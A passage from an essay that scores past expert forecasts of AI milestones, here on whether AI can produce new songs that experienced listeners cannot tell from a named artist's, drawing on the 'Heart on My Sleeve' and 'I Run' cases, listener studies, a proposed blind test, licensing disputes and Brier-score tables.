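| 2022 median | 2029 | about 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2023 aggregate | 2028 or 2029 | about 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

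If the milestone became feasible in 2025, the 2016 respondents who named years predicted it about one year too late, and the 2016 aggregate forecast was two or three years too late. The 2022 respondents predicted a wait of seven years, which was about four years too long. The 2023 respondents answered months before good generators appeared and expected to wait about five years, but the wait was one or two. If the milestone requires the event itself and not just feasibility, the order reverses, and the later surveys score best because they expected less by now.

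Levermore's twelve-month allowance would slightly improve the event scores, because it compares events up to December 2026 with forecasts for December 2025. The 5-, 10- and 20-year curve then gives a 47% chance of a hit and a score of 0.22. Under his own rule, which uses no curve, the forecast for a hit stays at 10% and the score at 0.01 until mid-2027, when the 50% forecast comes due and the score becomes 0.25.

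## Has AI made a song that listeners cannot tell from a named artist's?

The most famous fake of a named artist is "Heart on My Sleeve", which an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter977 released on April 4, 2023. He wrote the song, produced the backing track, sang it, and used software to change his voice into Drake's and The Weeknd's. The song became popular when he posted a clip on TikTok on April 15. Two days later Universal Music Group, which owns both singers' label, demanded that streaming services remove it. By then it had about 600,000 plays on Spotify and 15 million views on TikTok.

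The song meets two parts of the milestone, because it imitated particular artists and was new. Universal did not own it, and apparently had it removed from YouTube by claiming rights to a producer's spoken tag at the start. But a person chose the tune, rhymes and phrasing, and the software supplied only the timbre. The person also wrote the line about Selena Gomez, The Weeknd's former girlfriend, which is the kind of gossip that makes a fake convincing. The song didn't show that experienced listeners can't tell the difference either, because Ghostwriter977 advertised it as AI and nobody had listeners compare it with an unreleased Drake track without knowing which was which.

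In September 2023, Ghostwriter977's team submitted the song for a Grammy. Harvey Mason Jr., who heads the academy that runs the awards, first said it was eligible because a human had written it. Days later he ruled it out because neither the artists nor their label had approved the voices and the song wasn't commercially available. The song doesn't meet the milestone because a human wrote it.

### The song that fans took for Jorja Smith

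On October 29, 2025, the British producers Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue released the dance track "I Run" under the name HAVEN. Walker sang it and then used Suno to turn his voice into a woman's, asking for a "soulful" sound, according to Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race*. Many fans believed it was a new song by the British singer Jorja Smith, who denied any involvement.

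The song's US streams rose from about 290,000 over four days to more than 3.5 million over the same days a week later. That was fast enough for the Hot 100, and Complex reported that many people had expected the song to enter. Billboard kept it off the chart because of the copyright dispute, though it reached No. 8 on the magazine's dance chart. The Music reported that Britain's Official Charts, where the song had peaked at No. 56, suspended it after takedown notices were sent to streaming services. In late November the producers released a version with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, which reached No. 9 in Britain. Much of the song's appeal therefore did not depend on sounding like Smith.

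The confusion over "I Run" is better evidence than "Heart on My Sleeve", because nobody had told these listeners that the voice was artificial. But Walker had promoted the song with the hashtag "#jorjasmith", and people who have heard a rumour that a track is by Jorja Smith tend to hear her in it. A human soundalike could have caused the same confusion, and nobody counted how many listeners were fooled or how many recognised at once that it wasn't her.

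Smith's label, FAMM, alleges that an AI system trained on her catalogue also wrote the lyrics and the main melody, according to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025). Walker says he used AI only on the vocals. If FAMM is right, the case would come much closer to the milestone, since AI would have both written and sung a song that her fans took for hers.

### Can listeners tell AI music from human music?

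Neither song came with a listening test. Researchers have run several tests of AI music, but most measure whether listeners can tell it from human music in general, and others measure whether people can tell a cloned voice from the real one. The milestone requires a new AI song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new song by a particular artist. A song could pass as human-made, or copy Taylor Swift's voice perfectly, and still not sound like something she would write.

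The most widely reported result is that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. It comes from a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which Deezer (2025) commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos. Participants heard two AI clips and one human clip. All three were rock, and the human clip came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

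Deezer seems to have counted anyone who misjudged even one of the three clips as failing. Tossing a coin for each clip would produce a failure rate of 87.5%, so 97% is worse than guessing, probably because people assume music is human unless something sounds wrong. If listeners heard no difference and called one clip in five AI, they would get all three right 3.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8), almost exactly the 3% Deezer found. But listeners who could hear some difference, and flagged 18% of AI clips and 10% of human ones, would produce about the same result. Three clips are also weak evidence about AI music as a whole.

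The results depend heavily on the generator. In *SONICS* (2024), members of the public heard 25-second clips and identified 82% of the songs from Suno 3.5 as AI-made, but only 23% of those from one version of Udio. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners heard pairs of songs and chose the one that sounded "more realistic". The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Udio songs from the new collection scored 1,093, against 887 for those in the *SONICS* collection, which implies that listeners would choose the song from the new collection about 77% of the time. Several generators scored higher than human musicians.

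That last result doesn't quite show that listeners can't tell the songs apart. If they consistently pick the AI song as the more realistic one, they can hear a difference but misjudge which song is AI-made, and they might learn to judge correctly.

The most informative of these experiments is in *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were volunteers recruited through a Brazilian university and people paid to take part online. Each person heard four pairs of songs, each with one AI song and one human song. The AI songs came from Suno users on Reddit, so the researchers hadn't picked flattering or unflattering examples, and the human songs came from independent artists. Half the pairs were random, and the other half came from ten pairs that software had rated as very similar and the researchers had checked.

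The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or recognised a song, which left 308 participants and 1,232 answers. In 57% of answers, people named one of the two songs as AI-made, and in the rest they said "both", "neither" or that they couldn't tell. When they named one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing. For similar pairs they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics.

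The 66% figure is more relevant to this milestone than the 53%, because a good imitation and a real song by the same artist are similar by design. When both songs have the same style, a listener can concentrate on what is odd about the voice or the sound. But the 66% figure is uncertain, because there were only ten similar pairs, and the effect of similarity was only weakly significant (p = 0.10) once Figueiredo and colleagues allowed for some pairs being easier than others.

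People who had played an instrument for more than ten years had 1.7 to 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with people who had played for less than one, depending on the statistical model. If a beginner is right 60% of the time, the experienced player would be right 72% to 84% of the time. Knowing about AI music generators also helped, but years of formal musical education did not. The milestone's "experienced listeners" would presumably be harder to fool than the average participant.

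However, ordinary users made all the AI songs, in February 2025 or earlier. Suno has since replaced its models more than once, and a lab attempting the milestone could choose the best of thousands of songs. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza et al., 2026) describes AI music as "nearly indistinguishable from human compositions", but also reports recurring flaws in a collection of 361,000 tracks, including unidiomatic chord progressions and passages that no human could physically play. A good musician might notice either. Other flaws, such as regular patterns in the sound's frequencies, mainly help detection software and don't count against the milestone unless people can hear them.

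### Can listeners tell a cloned voice from the real one?

Researchers have tested this more thoroughly for speech than for singing. In one of two experiments in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), participants heard two voices saying different things and judged whether they belonged to the same person. Some pairs combined a real speaker with a clone of that speaker, while others combined two recordings of one person or of two different people. Participants were bad at detecting the clones. The same design would work for singers, ideally with fans as judges, because people who have listened to a voice for years may notice more than strangers do.

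The evidence on singing is mostly indirect. *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (2025) describes the best singing clones as "virtually indistinguishable from authentic recordings", but this claim appears in its introduction, as a reason to build software that identifies the singer. It also notes that the singer is unrecognisable in poor clones. In *From Real to Cloned Singer Identification* (2024), Desblancs, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues trained software to recognise popular singers. It did worse on clones of those singers than on real recordings, so these clones had lost or distorted something that identifies a singer, though human listeners may not have noticed.

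### The blind test that would settle it

No published test seems to have compared new AI songs with new songs by a living pop artist. The nearest equivalent is in *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026), where participants compared a piece by Beethoven with a machine-made one. Of the 20 people with at least 11 years of musical education, nine correctly picked Beethoven's piece as the human one, nine picked the machine's and two were unsure. That looks like guessing, but with only 18 choices, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 74%. The test also used a single pair of pieces, with no singing, lyrics or studio production to imitate.

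An artist with a finished album could provide a much better test in the week before its release. Suppose she has 12 songs that nobody outside the studio has heard. A lab trains a system on her earlier work, generates as many songs as it likes and submits its best 12. A hundred experienced listeners, including devoted fans and producers, hear 12 pairs each and say which song in each pair is hers. That makes 1,200 judgements, of which guessing would get about 600 right.

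No test can prove that listeners do no better than chance, so the organisers have to decide how much better than chance they will tolerate. If they accept any true accuracy below 55%, the imitation passes when listeners get no more than 631 answers right, or 52.6%. A perfect imitation would then pass about 96% of the time, and one that listeners can spot 55% of the time would pass 5% of the time. These figures assume independent judgements. In practice, one strange song could affect a hundred answers, so adding a second artist would improve the test more than adding another hundred listeners.

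The test also needs a check that people are paying attention, because careless answers push the score towards 50% and make AI songs seem harder to identify than they are. In the Brazilian experiment, the last pair consisted of the opening of Beethoven's Fifth and a song whose first line said that it wasn't human. A third of those who reached this pair failed to recognise the Beethoven or to pick out the AI song.

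The artist doesn't have to be a star. A little-known singer with a dozen unreleased songs and a hundred loyal fans would do.

### Why nobody has run it

The companies with the best song generators have good reasons not to imitate anyone. Suno blocks requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist, and still did so when it released its version 6 models in September 2026, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Such filters explain why the public hasn't seen many attempts, but they aren't evidence that the models could produce a convincing imitation, since a company afraid of lawsuits would block the requests either way. The filters also don't prevent every imitation. For "I Run", Walker got a voice that people took for Smith's, and he says he never asked for her.

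The fear of lawsuits is well founded. When the three major labels sued Suno and Udio in June 2024, their complaints included AI songs that closely resembled old hits such as "Johnny B. Goode". Those examples suggest that the models had learned much about individual artists, although the songs were near copies of old ones, not new work. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) reports that Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and Warner settled with Suno a month later. Suno trained version 6 on licensed Warner recordings and its users' data, but Universal and Sony sued again within days of the release. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). The songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians have also filed a class action accusing Suno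 of exploiting their identities, which it denies.

Licences could eventually make the test possible. Under the Warner deal, artists can opt in to the use of their names, voices and compositions in new AI songs, according to Barchart's *Warner Music Group and Suno forge groundbreaking partnership*. Axios reports that Suno plans products built around artists who agree and get paid. An artist who opts in could supply unreleased songs for comparison, but a company selling official imitations may not want to publicise that fans can't tell them from the originals.

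On the capability reading, none of these obstacles counts against the milestone.

### Could a leading lab do it?

The answer is probably yes. Casual listeners do no better than chance at telling random human songs from Suno songs made by hobbyists. A leading lab could train a generator on one artist's whole catalogue, use a language model to imitate the lyrics, correct the timbre with a voice clone and pay fans to choose the best results. It could also pick an artist who is easy to copy. Artists also change style. Taylor Swift has gone from country to synth-pop to folk, so listeners can't reject a song just because it sounds unlike her last album. Under the survey's definition, a lab that started in December 2026 would have until late 2027 to finish.

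The main reason for doubt is that similar pairs and musical experience both seem to help listeners spot AI songs, and the milestone combines them. Fans may also notice things that no experiment has measured, such as a rhyme the artist would avoid or a story that doesn't fit her life. No fully generated fake seems to have fooled Drake's fans for long, although plenty of hobbyists would enjoy fooling them and can use open-source song generators, which no company can filter once people have downloaded them. That is some further evidence, but open-source generators tend to lag behind commercial ones, and a hobbyist has far less money than Google.

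There is perhaps a one in five chance that the task is still not feasible. If it is feasible, it most likely became so in late 2025, within a range from early 2025 to the end of 2026. That is slightly later than the date for an AI-made hit, because experienced listeners who are trying to catch a fake are harder to satisfy than the public. The survey's respondents tended to expect the imitation to come first.

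If the milestone is read as an event that must actually have happened, it had not been met by December 5, 2026, because nobody had publicly shown that experienced listeners cannot tell an AI-made song from one by the named artist. Someone who counts a cloned voice on a human-written song could date the milestone to April 2023, but that ignores who produced the song.

The table uses the same method as the one for the hit.

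| Forecast | Date for 50% | Implied chance by December 2026 | Brier score, capability reading (met) | Brier score, event reading (not met) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 median, fixed probabilities | 2026 | 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2016 median, fixed years | before 2026 | 61% | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 2016 aggregate | early 2027 | 48% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 2022 median | 2027 | about 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2023 aggregate | by 2028 | about 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

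If the task became feasible in late 2025, the 2016 respondents who named years predicted the date to within about a year, almost a decade ahead. The 2022 respondents expected it to take five years when it took a little over three, and the 2023 respondents expected nearly five when it took about two. The 2016 fixed-years group has the best capability score and the worst event score because it gave the highest probability.

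The 2023 forecast of even odds by 2028 isn't due yet, so its low score on the event reading could still get worse. One artist willing to lend an unreleased album would be enough to change the outcome.
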